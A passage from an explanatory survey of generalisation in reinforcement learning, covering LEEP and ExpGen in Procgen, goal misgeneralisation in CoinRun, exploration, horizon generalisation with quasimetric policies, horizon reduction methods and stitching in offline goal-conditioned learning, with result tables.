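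The probabilities in the second row are proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The paper proves that this is the best rule for an agent without memory when the number of guesses is unlimited. On a training picture, one label has probability 1, so an agent following the rule always guesses that label.

When an agent doesn't know which environment it is in, its best action may be one that isn't the best in any of them. Suppose two environments are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first and −2 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third always earns 0. The third action isn't the best in either environment, but it has the highest average reward, since the other two average −0.5. Training separately in each environment would never favour it. Adding the same amount of randomness to every decision isn't a reliable solution either. A good policy should be random only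 where training has left the right action uncertain, because random moves elsewhere can take the agent off a route it has already learned.

This explanation matters most when an agent can recover from a mistake. If a wrong guess ended the episode, the best strategy would be to choose the most likely label, as in ordinary classification. The framework also doesn't explain why a network assigns the highest probability to the wrong label, which could well result from observational overfitting. And the proposition no longer holds if the prior leaves out the kind of environment used in testing.

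### Using disagreement between policies

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a complex game, so the paper approximates it with LEEP. This method draws four overlapping subsets of the training levels and trains one PPO policy on each. If the policies disagree about a new level, the training levels probably didn't contain enough information to determine what to do there. LEEP combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action, then rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1. This makes the combined policy more random where the four disagree. During training, LEEP also penalizes each policy for straying too far from the combined one.

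The paper tested LEEP on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. On new levels, it clearly outscored PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test score fell during training and ended below that of the untrained, random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. Four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so the benefit doesn't come only from having several policies.

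The paper's experiments used games chosen for their large generalisation gaps. Zisselman and colleagues later ran LEEP on all 16 Procgen games, and it beat PPO on new levels in only three. They compared it with their own method, ExpGen, which trains ten reward-seeking policies and a separate agent that tries to visit as many different states as possible, regardless of reward. At test time, ExpGen follows the reward-seeking policies when enough of them agree, and otherwise lets the exploring agent act for a few steps. The table shows average scores for six of the games after 25 million training steps.

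| Game | PPO, training | PPO, new | LEEP, training | LEEP, new | ExpGen, training | ExpGen, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 6.1 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| BigFish | 8.9 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 6.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 34.3 | 31.0 |
| Miner | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

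LEEP scored badly in StarPilot and Miner even on the training levels, so its low scores there are not mainly failures of generalisation. Part of the reason may be that its four policies split the experience that a single PPO agent would get. The results in Maze and Heist are better evidence for the theory. In both games, the right route depends on the level, so an agent can't succeed just by ignoring colours and textures.

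ExpGen's success there depends on exploring carrying over better than seeking reward. After training on 200 mazes, the exploring agent scored 1.7% lower in new mazes, while an agent trained to reach the goal scored 38.8% lower. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that reward leads to one specific behaviour that an agent can memorise, while exploration is more varied. However, exploring during a test is risky in settings where a single wrong action could be disastrous. In Dodgeball, every method they tested still did poorly on new levels.

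### Agents that play well but pursue the wrong goal

In a third kind of failure, the agent remains skilful. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a PPO agent on this version and then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and running to the right had earned exactly the same reward. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where the agent earns little reward in the new environment because it acts capably towards a different goal from the intended one.

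In the ten-by-ten grid world, the equivalent is a policy that takes the agent from any position to the cell five right and three up from the original start. Unlike the memorised route, this policy copes with random starts and unexpected detours, but it fails when the goal moves. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for telling such a policy from one that has broken down. It compares the probability of the agent's path if the agent were pursuing some goal with its probability if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

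An agent will hit some coins by accident on its way to the end of a level, so the share it collects can be misleading. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for the paper's baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues also compared their agent with a policy that could not see the coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than that policy, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

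More levels of the same kind would not solve this problem. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) splits the generalisation gap into two parts. Intrinsic error arises because training covers a limited number of episodes, and external error arises because the test environment differs from the training environment. For a policy chosen in advance, intrinsic error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes would cut it to about a tenth. Learned policies are harder to analyse, because they depend on the episodes used to train them. External error does not tend to shrink as episodes are added. Even a million training levels with the coin at the end would reward an agent no more for seeking the coin than for heading to the end of the level.

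A small change to the levels can help much more. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each training level were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But how much variety an agent needs depends on the game. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, where the cheese could appear anywhere within a region around the top right corner. Agents kept heading for the corner unless the region was quite large.

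Features other than position can also take the place of the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, which each used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

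Different parts of one agent can learn different substitutes for the intended goal. PPO trains a policy alongside a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest at the wall that ends the level, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. In a modified version where the agent could pass through the wall, it did so all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

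These experiments show that the training reward doesn't always determine which goal an agent learns, but they don't let us predict that goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are easier to learn or that provide more frequent feedback, as collecting keys does, but it is easier to give such explanations after a test than before it. Goal misgeneralisation also can't explain why agents stand still or get stuck, as they did in the altered Amidar games, because it occurs only when agents keep their skills after the change.

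### Exploring more widely during training

An agent that trains on a single task needs to explore only until it finds the best route. States away from that route don't affect its score, but they can matter a great deal in a related task. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) shows this with a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent starts in one corner and has to reach the next corner along the same edge. In the test, the goal is in the same place, but the agent starts in a different corner.

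The agent stores the estimated value of each action in each cell in a table. It has no neural network, so misleading visual features can't play a part. Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring. One usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. The other adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and chooses the action with the largest value of

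Q(s, a) + c√(log t / N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, N(s, a) is how many times the agent has tried that action there, t is the total number of steps so far, and c sets the size of the bonus. Over 100 runs, both agents quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the new corner, the agent with the bonus still reliably found the best route, while the other did worse and its results varied widely between runs.

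Weltevrede and colleagues found the same pattern with neural networks in their four-room world. They trained DQN agents that started out acting at random and became less random over time, reaching their final level of randomness after 50,000 to 500,000 steps. All the agents earned nearly the same returns in training, but those that stayed random for longer learned the best action in more of the states they could reach and earned higher returns from new starting positions. They also did better in the test rooms whose doorway arrangements were unreachable in training.

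In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for this last result based on observational overfitting. They built a cross-shaped world with the goal in the centre. In each of four training tasks, the agent starts on a different arm and the background has a different colour. Along the best routes, the agent can choose the right move from the colour alone. If it wanders onto other arms, however, the right move changes while the colour stays the same. Wide exploration therefore breaks the link between colour and action, and a policy that has learned to ignore the colour is more likely to cope with a new one.

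Explore-Go begins each episode with a random number of exploratory steps before the PPO agent takes over and starts to learn. In the cross-shaped world, it learned more slowly than plain PPO but ended with similar training scores, and it did much better with new background colours. In Procgen, Explore-Go seemed to do better than PPO on new levels in three of the 16 games and slightly worse in two, with no clear difference in the other 11. The researchers suspect that their exploring agent was not good enough at finding new situations in these more complicated games.

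Jiang and colleagues had more success in Procgen with a method called EDE, which directs the agent towards states where several value estimates disagree. Its median score on new levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the method it builds on. Part of this gain may reflect better learning on the training levels, as they acknowledge that exploration can also speed up training. Two exploration methods that work well on Atari did worse than plain DQN in Procgen. Both direct the agent towards uncertainty of every kind, including uncertainty about which level it is in, which more data of the same kind can't remove. There is also some evidence that exploration guided by uncertainty helps on tasks with new reward functions. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) found that agents needed less data to learn policies for such tasks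 when they explored where their value estimates were most uncertain.

Exploration helps only if the training levels contain the situations that would correct the policy. In the picture-guessing task, DQN had seen the result of every guess on every training picture, but it still repeated its mistakes on new pictures. In the CoinRun experiment's training levels, reaching the coin ends the episode, and the coin is always next to the final wall, so the agent never sees a coin anywhere else, however widely it explores.

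## Can an agent trained on nearby goals reach distant ones?

A goal-conditioned policy receives a goal along with the current state, so one policy can serve many goals. Unlike the CoinRun agent, an agent with such a policy doesn't have to infer its goal from the reward. It can still fail if the goal is much further away than any it was trained on. Training on distant goals is often impractical, because an agent that hasn't yet learned the way rarely gets there by chance, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, the number of steps a task requires.

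A low score on distant goals can have two causes. The agent may have trained on long tasks and failed to learn them, or it may have learned short tasks and failed to extend what it learned to longer ones. Only the second is a failure to generalise. We can't tell the two apart from the score alone, so we also need to know how long the training tasks were.

### Horizon generalisation and planning invariance

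In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) study whether an agent trained on nearby goals can reach distant ones when the environment's rules and appearance stay the same. In their formal definition, a policy generalises over the horizon if being optimal for all pairs of starts and goals less than some distance c apart makes it optimal for all pairs, however far apart. They also use "horizon generalisation" more loosely to mean that a policy gets better at distant goals after training on nearby ones. Many earlier methods that build planning into reinforcement learning may have had some of this ability, but researchers typically didn't measure it because they tested the methods on the same range of goals as in training.

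The paper links horizon generalisation to a second property, planning invariance. Suppose a planner picks a waypoint w on the way from state s to goal g. A policy π is planning invariant if it chooses the same action whether it is heading for the goal or for the waypoint:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w), where w = PLAN(s, g)

For example, an agent heading for the far end of a building should take the same first step as one heading for a door along the way. To test this, researchers can run the policy once with the final goal and once with a series of waypoints. If the waypoints help a lot, the policy isn't planning invariant.

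### How short-range success could extend to any distance

The argument relies on a measure of distance called a quasimetric. Here d(s, g) measures how long the agent needs to get from s to g. It is zero from a state to itself, positive otherwise, and obeys the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

The shortest path from a state s to a goal g can't take longer than a path through a waypoint w. Unlike ordinary distance, a quasimetric can differ by direction. For example, jumping off a ledge is quicker than climbing back up. A quasimetric policy always takes the action that leaves the shortest distance to the goal.

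Some neural networks have the triangle inequality built into their structure, so their distance estimates obey it even before training. If such a network has learned that B is five steps from A and C is five steps from B, it must estimate that C is at most ten steps from A, even if it never saw A and C in the same episode.

Myers and colleagues prove by induction that a quasimetric policy can generalise over the horizon:

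1. Assume that the policy is optimal for every start and goal less than c apart.
2. Take a goal less than 2c away. The shortest route to it passes through a waypoint less than c away, and the policy already knows the best action for reaching that waypoint.
3. By planning invariance, the policy takes the same action when it is heading for the goal. This step is therefore on a shortest route, and the same reasoning applies to the next one.
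4. The policy is now optimal for all distances below 2c. Repeating the argument extends this to 4c, 8c and so on.

In the empty ten-by-ten grid, a planning-invariant agent that can reach every goal fewer than five steps away can also reach every goal fewer than ten steps away, and therefore every goal fewer than twenty steps away. This covers the whole grid, since no two cells are more than 18 steps apart. Without planning invariance, this is not guaranteed. The paper constructs a policy that acts optimally for goals up to H steps away but takes a wrong action for a goal H + 1 steps away.

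The first step of the proof is demanding because the policy must be optimal for every nearby pair. If a wall with one doorway divides the grid and the agent has never learned to go through the doorway, it will fail to reach any goal on the other side, even if it handles every other short trip perfectly. The theorem also covers only new combinations of familiar states, so it doesn't apply to a maze the agent has never seen.

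The distances must also reflect routes the agent can take. Straight-line distance obeys the triangle inequality and can guide an agent between neighbouring cells of a maze, but an agent that follows it will run into a wall if the goal is behind one. Myers and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by using a distance based on how likely the best policy is to reach the goal. A neural network has to learn that distance from data. If the network learns short distances correctly, the triangle inequality stops it from overestimating long ones but not from underestimating them.

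### How quickly success falls with distance

In practice, a policy succeeds less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues describe this loss with η, the share of its success rate that the policy keeps after each doubling. If the policy always succeeds at some starting distance, its success rate after k doublings is ηᵏ. After three doublings, the success rate is 51% if η = 0.8 and 12.5% if η = 0.5.

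They also define the policy's reach, which adds up its success rate over all distances. With the starting distance as the unit, a policy that always succeeds up to that distance and never beyond it has a reach of 1. The next stretch, from 1 to 2, has length 1, the one after it has length 2, then 4, and so on. In the worst case, the success rate drops to its next level at the beginning of each stretch, which gives

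Reach = 1 + η(2 − 1) + η²(4 − 2) + η³(8 − 4) + …

The first term is 1, the second is η, and each later term is 2η times the one before, because the stretch is twice as long and the success rate is η times as high. If η is below 0.5, the terms shrink and the sum is 1 + η/(1 − 2η). If η is 0.5 or above, they don't shrink, so the sum is infinite.

| η | Success after one doubling | After three | After ten | Worst-case reach |
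|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% | Almost 0 | 1.125 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 6.4% | 0.01% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | Infinite |
| 0.8 | 80% | 51% | 11% | Infinite |

Infinite reach therefore doesn't mean that the agent can reliably reach distant goals. A policy with η = 0.5 has infinite reach but succeeds only about once in a thousand attempts after ten doublings. For most practical purposes, the success rate at the distance we care about is more informative than reach.

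### Mazes, ants and humanoids

Myers and colleagues first tested these ideas in a small maze. They recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps, in which only 14% of start-goal pairs occurred in the same walk. One policy used distances estimated directly from the walks. For a second policy, the researchers replaced each distance with the length of the shortest route through any waypoint, and repeated this until nothing changed. The second policy generalised almost perfectly to distant goals. The replacement procedure is close to a standard shortest-path algorithm, so the result mainly confirms that the principle works when the agent can store every distance in a table.

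They then trained neural networks in the same maze by contrastive reinforcement learning, which teaches a network to recognise which states tend to follow a given state and action. CMD-1, a method with a quasimetric network, had an η of about 0.8. Methods that measured the straight-line distance between learned representations of state and goal had an η of about 0.5, and one with an unconstrained network did worse. As the theory predicts, the policies that gained least from waypoints also tended to keep the most success at longer distances, though the comparison covers only five trained policies. A random policy was the exception. It is perfectly planning invariant because it ignores the goal, but it is bad at reaching even nearby goals.

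Myers and colleagues next trained agents to control a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The agents trained for 100 million steps on goals at most 10 metres away and were tested on more distant ones. Both the learning algorithm and the network's structure affected performance. Some success carried over to longer distances, but no method generalised perfectly. They also compared CMD-1 with contrastive learning without a quasimetric network, using an ant in a winding corridor and a humanoid robot. They again trained on goals within 10 metres, and measured η from 5 to 10 metres, from 15 to 30 and from 25 to 50. CMD-1 generalised better in both environments.

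The figure for 5 to 10 metres measures performance within the training range, so only the other two test generalisation. Those two need to be read together with the success rates, because a policy that succeeds 4% of the time at 25 metres and 3% at 50 has an η of 0.75 but is nearly useless at both distances.

### Much longer mazes

OGBench, a public collection of goal-reaching tasks, allows a harder test. It is designed for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment. Some of its maze datasets contain long recordings of a robot wandering around, while others contain only short trips. Comparing agents trained on each kind helps show whether an agent fails because it can't learn a long task or because it can't extend what it learned from short ones.

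*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) presents MQE, a method that combines a quasimetric network with a consistency rule. The rule is that the distance from the current state to the goal should equal the distance from a later state in the same recording, plus the number of steps between the two states. MQE picks the later state at random, sometimes one step ahead and sometimes many. In the largest humanoid maze, with short recordings, MQE succeeded in 26.5% of attempts with this random choice, compared with 1.7% when the later state was always 50 steps ahead and none when it was always the next state.

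The researchers also built a "colossal" ant maze, 50% larger in each dimension than OGBench's "giant" one. Crossing it can take 4,000 steps, but each of the short recordings covers only 4 metres. The table shows success rates in percent. CMD and QRL also use quasimetric networks, CRL uses contrastive learning without a quasimetric network, and HIQL generates its own subgoals.

| Maze | Recordings | MQE | QRL | CMD | HIQL | CRL |
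|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant, moving point | Long | 72.8 | 68.5 | 45.3 | 45.9 | 27.4 |
| Giant, moving point | Short | 59.2 | 49.7 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Colossal, ant | Long | 48.6 | 0.0 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| Colossal, ant | Short | 27.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Giant, humanoid | Long | 46.5 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 0.7 |
| Giant, humanoid | Short | 26.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

In the point maze, HIQL clearly failed to extend to distant goals. It reached 46% of the goals after training on long recordings but none after training on short ones. QRL scored zero in the ant maze after both kinds of training. It couldn't learn the task even from long recordings, so its result with short ones doesn't show whether it can generalise from nearby goals to distant ones. In the point maze, where it did learn, QRL kept most of its success when trained on short recordings.

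CMD lost most of its success in all three mazes, despite its quasimetric network. The triangle inequality may be useful, but it is clearly not enough over these distances, and the η of 0.8 in the small maze predicted performance at these distances poorly. MQE lost 19% of its success with the moving point and 43% with each robot. The two kinds of recordings may differ in more than length, so the comparison isn't perfect.

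Newer results are better. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a method called BGP succeeded in 75% of attempts in the giant humanoid maze with long recordings and 69% with short ones, a relative drop of only 8%. The best older method in that comparison succeeded in 12% and 3%.

Zheng and colleagues also tested MQE on a real robot arm. The training data contained single actions, such as putting a banana on a plate, but no sequences of them, so tasks with several objects required the arm to join pieces of experience, which is known as stitching. Given a picture of the desired result, the arm succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts with one object, 10 with two, 4 with three and 2 with four. The other three methods never succeeded with four objects. If every object had an independent 80% chance of success, we would expect about 8 successes with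 three objects and 6 with four. Longer sequences therefore seem to add difficulty beyond that of the individual actions, although 15 attempts are too few to be sure.

### Long tasks that agents fail to learn

Training on distant goals as well might avoid the problem, but it can make an agent worse at reaching nearby ones. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) trained policies to imitate recorded actions, using states from further and further ahead in the recordings as goals. The policies became worse at reaching nearby goals, probably because an action reveals more about where a robot will be in ten steps than in a thousand. Policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less, and how much depended on the training objective. Some policies still performed well when the training goals included distant ones but favoured nearby ones. The decline matters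 because the induction argument starts from perfect performance on short trips.

Agents may also fail to learn the long tasks themselves. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained offline methods on four of the hardest tasks in the OGBench family, with up to a billion recorded steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount. In one task, a robot arm has to move eight cubes into place. In two others, it presses buttons to solve a grid puzzle in which the lights affect each other. The fourth is the giant humanoid maze, in which a route can take thousands of steps (*Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, 2026).

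None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with the eight cubes. Their scores often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. Park and colleagues had removed test goals that might require generalising beyond the data, and gave the agents exact positions instead of images. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or a smaller puzzle when they learned from recordings made by the same program, so poor data is an unlikely explanation. The agents failed to learn long tasks from ample experience, and a test on the training tasks would have revealed this.

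Larger networks helped only partly. The researchers tried one with 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, which took eight days to train. They also changed the learning rate, the batch size, the type of network and other settings, but no change helped much across all four tasks. Some changes, including training five times as long, did help in the humanoid maze, so the evidence for a fundamental barrier is weaker there.

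### Why shortening the horizon helps

Park and colleagues blame the horizon for two separate problems. The first concerns how agents estimate the value of an action. In temporal-difference learning, the agent adjusts each estimate towards the next reward plus its own estimate for the next state. An error near the goal can therefore spread backwards through every earlier state. Looking n steps ahead shortens the chain:

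target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

Here Q(sₙ, aₙ) is the estimated value of taking action aₙ in the state reached n steps later. On a 4,000-step route, the one-step method needs a chain of about 4,000 estimates, but with n = 50 the chain has about 80.

The researchers tested this explanation with a simulated combination lock. The agent must choose the correct one of two actions at every step, and any mistake sends it back to the start. They compared one-step and 64-step versions of DQN on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. The one-step version's performance fell faster as the locks got longer. Both versions fitted their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values. Its errors also grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning rates did little to fix this.

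The second problem is that choosing an action can be hard even when the value estimates are good. The best first step towards a distant goal may depend on the layout of the whole maze. In a hierarchical policy, one part chooses a subgoal and another chooses actions to reach it. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, compares 32 possible subgoals, picks the one with the highest estimated value and imitates recorded actions that lead there. It also uses n-step value estimates, so it shortens both horizons. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though neither mastered them all. The benefit of subgoals suggests that the ordinary policies weren't planning invariant, since a planning-invariant policy would gain nothing from them.

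### What a shorter horizon can hide

Shortening the horizon isn't always safe. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent that learns only from segments of a fixed length H may be unable to identify the best policy, even with unlimited data and a perfect network. They give three examples:

- The first action decides whether the episode ends with a reward, but the training segments begin after that action and end before the outcome. Good and bad first actions then produce identical data.
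- A greedy action earns 1 point per step but triggers a large penalty after the segment ends. With 11 steps and a penalty of 100, always being greedy looks like a gain of 11 points but actually loses 89. A patient agent would score 0.
- Two routes pass through different states, but the agent's internal representation treats them as the same until after the segment ends.

Nidadala and Guthi call a problem H-sufficient if segments of length H contain enough information to identify an optimal policy. Their result is correct under its assumptions, but these are strict. In two of the examples, the agent never sees the decision that matters. In the second, it ignores everything after the segment, whereas the n-step target above ends with an estimate of all later rewards. If the state records whether the agent has been greedy, that estimate can carry the penalty back to the earlier decisions. Nidadala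 and Guthi don't dispute Park and colleagues' results. They show that success on those tasks doesn't make the approach safe for every task, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that n-step methods assume the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches.

### Learning short segments first

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, shorten the chain of estimates without cutting off the rest of the route. Their method, DCRL, repeatedly splits a recorded route in half until only single steps remain. It then learns the values of the shortest segments first and combines them:

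V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g)

The value of reaching a goal in k steps is γᵏ, so multiplying the values of two segments gives the value of the combined route. An eight-step route needs three rounds of combining, from one step to two, four and eight. If the agent can look 50 steps ahead, the longest chain of estimates for a 4,000-step route is 7, compared with 79 for ordinary n-step learning.

A recorded route may include detours, so DCRL also passes values between recordings to find shorter routes. The order of training matters. When Jeon and Lee trained on long segments before short ones, success in the giant humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%.

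The table shows their success rates in percent on five long tasks. Four of the tasks have a billion recorded steps each, and the fifth, which involves four cubes, has 100 million.

| Task | One-step learning | n-step learning | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze | 3 | 78 | 42 | 93 |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 19 | 92 | 90 | 100 |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 13 | 53 | 55 | 87 |
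| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 11 | 49 | 55 | 64 |

Looking several steps ahead accounts for most of the improvement in the maze and the puzzles, and DCRL adds to it. QRL, whose quasimetric network enforces the triangle inequality, averaged only 1% on the same tasks, so the inequality alone doesn't solve the learning problem either. These results don't show how well DCRL would extend from short recordings to long routes, because the recordings were long. DCRL also assumes that each action always has the same result. In an unpredictable environment, the average value of a whole route generally isn't the product of the average values of its parts.

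DCRL is weakest on the cube tasks, where SHARSA's subgoals work better. These tasks take fewer steps than crossing the humanoid maze, so Jeon and Lee conclude that a long horizon isn't the only source of difficulty. The number of ways to arrange the cubes may also matter, but their experiments don't test this.

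## Can an agent combine parts of tasks it learned separately?

An agent trained on OGBench's short recordings faced two difficulties at once, because the routes were long and no recording covered a whole route. The lack of a complete recording can make an agent fail even when the route has only two steps.

Stitching means reaching a goal from a starting point when training includes both, but never together. For example, a traveller might combine a familiar walk to the taxi stand with a taxi ride to somewhere new. In *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers also use the word for other abilities, such as finding a good route that is rare in the data. More data makes a rare route easier to find, but it doesn't supply a combination of start and goal that the data can never contain.

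### A missing route between five states

Ghugare and colleagues illustrate the problem with a world of five states and two actions, right and up. One policy goes up at each step, producing recordings of the route 2 → 3 → 5. Another goes right at each step, producing recordings of 1 → 3 → 4. The agent then has to get from 2 to 4, which requires going up to 3 and then right. The data contains both moves, but no recording includes both state 2 and state 4.

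Many methods learn from such data by imitating past outcomes. They take a recorded action, treat a later state in the same recording as its goal, and train a network to predict the action from the current state and the goal. Before the agent reaches the end of a route, the five-state world provides only six different examples:

| Current state | Goal | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Right |
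| 1 | 4 | Right |
| 3 | 4 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | Up |
| 2 | 5 | Up |
| 3 | 5 | Up |

A million more recordings would repeat these examples without adding the pair (2, 4), because each recording follows one policy from beginning to end. More data usually helps a network because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, but here they don't. An agent that switched between the two policies at random in state 3 would sometimes travel from 2 to 4. Ghugare and colleagues measure stitching on the pairs that such a mixture can produce. On average, the mixture visits each state as often as the original policies do, but it connects the states differently.

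A network still has to choose an action for the missing pair, and it may be right by luck. The rules "go up from state 2, whatever the goal" and "go right whenever the goal is 4" both fit all six examples, but only the first gives the right first move from state 2. In a similar five-state world, Ghugare and colleagues trained ten copies of the Decision Transformer, an imitation method that uses the same type of network as language models. Each copy learned a shortcut of this kind, and three reached the goal while seven failed. When the researchers changed the data so that the right first move depended on the goal, all ten failed. The same change in a seven-state world cut the number of successful copies from ten to none. A few successes on unseen pairs are therefore weak evidence that a method can stitch.

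### How value passes from one recording to another

Temporal-difference learning can find the missing route because it learns from single steps. Let Q(s, a, g) be the estimated value of action a in state s when the goal is g, with a reward of 1 for entering the goal. In the one-step form that DQN uses, the target for this estimate is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. In Monte Carlo learning, the target is the return over the rest of the episode. For goal 4 and γ = 0.9, temporal-difference learning works like this:

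1. The recording 1 → 3 → 4 shows that going right from state 3 reaches the goal. The value of that action rises to 1.
2. The recording 2 → 3 → 5 shows that going up from state 2 leads to state 3. The target for that action is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
3. In state 2, the agent now goes up, and in state 3 it goes right.

The agent has to evaluate the second recording for goal 4, even though the recording never reaches that goal. Monte Carlo learning doesn't help here, because every recording that contains state 2 ends in state 5 and so has a return of 0 for goal 4. If the agent stores its values in a table, the value of going up from state 2 will stay at 0 for this goal, however many recordings the agent sees.

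Monte Carlo learning does have the advantage that its targets are correct on average for the policy that produced the data, while temporal-difference targets include any errors in the agent's own estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, because Monte Carlo targets add up random rewards over a whole episode and so vary more.

The five-state argument relies on two recordings passing through exactly the same state. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) compares an ant on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in a room, whose path rarely does. A walking robot's state includes many joint angles and velocities, so two of its recordings almost never share exactly the same state. A neural network can carry value from one recording to the other only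 if it gives similar values to similar states. But a network that does this might also let a Monte Carlo method stitch.

### The overlap in D4RL

D4RL is a widely used collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning, and its designers intended its mazes to test stitching. Imitation methods had done very well on them, which seemed to contradict the argument from the five-state world. But Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the supposedly unseen pairs of start and goal did occur together in the training data, so an agent could score well by imitating recordings of much the same trips.

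The overlap came from how D4RL's designers collected the recordings. The recorded agent started in one region of the maze and went to goals in a few other regions, and the tests used similar starts and goals. The agent's direction also depended largely on where it was. In the top row of the U-shaped maze, for example, it always moved right, so a policy could learn the correct move there without using the goal.

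Ghugare and colleagues made new recordings in the same mazes. They gave each data-collecting policy its own region, with only a small overlap between regions, and chose starts and goals at random so that the recordings included travel in both directions. The test trips began in one region and ended in another.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, accept that the original D4RL mazes don't test stitching, which is partly why they created the short recordings in their own collection. Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), however, repeat the older view in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, writing that D4RL's ant mazes lack complete recordings from start to goal. They state this when describing their set-up, whereas Ghugare and colleagues based their finding on an analysis of the data.

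The overlap also makes low scores harder to interpret. In one of D4RL's medium ant mazes, Lei and colleagues list scores of 0.8 for the Decision Transformer and 78.5 for IQL, a temporal-difference method. If most of the test trips are in the data, an inability to stitch may not be the main reason for the gap. The Decision Transformer might also be worse at picking out good routes from poor recordings.

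### Adding the missing examples

Ghugare and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer and RvS, a simpler imitation method, on the new recordings. Agents trained with either method struggled to travel between regions. Ten times as much data barely improved the Decision Transformer's results, and extra layers had no effect, as we would expect if the data lacks the necessary combinations.

The researchers then created such combinations artificially, with a method they call temporal data augmentation:

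1. Before training, sort all recorded states into groups of nearby states.
2. Take an ordinary training example, such as "in state 2, go up to reach state 3".
3. Choose another recorded state from the same group as the goal. In the five-state world, this could be state 3 in the recording 1 → 3 → 4.
4. Replace the goal with a state that comes later in that other recording, such as state 4.

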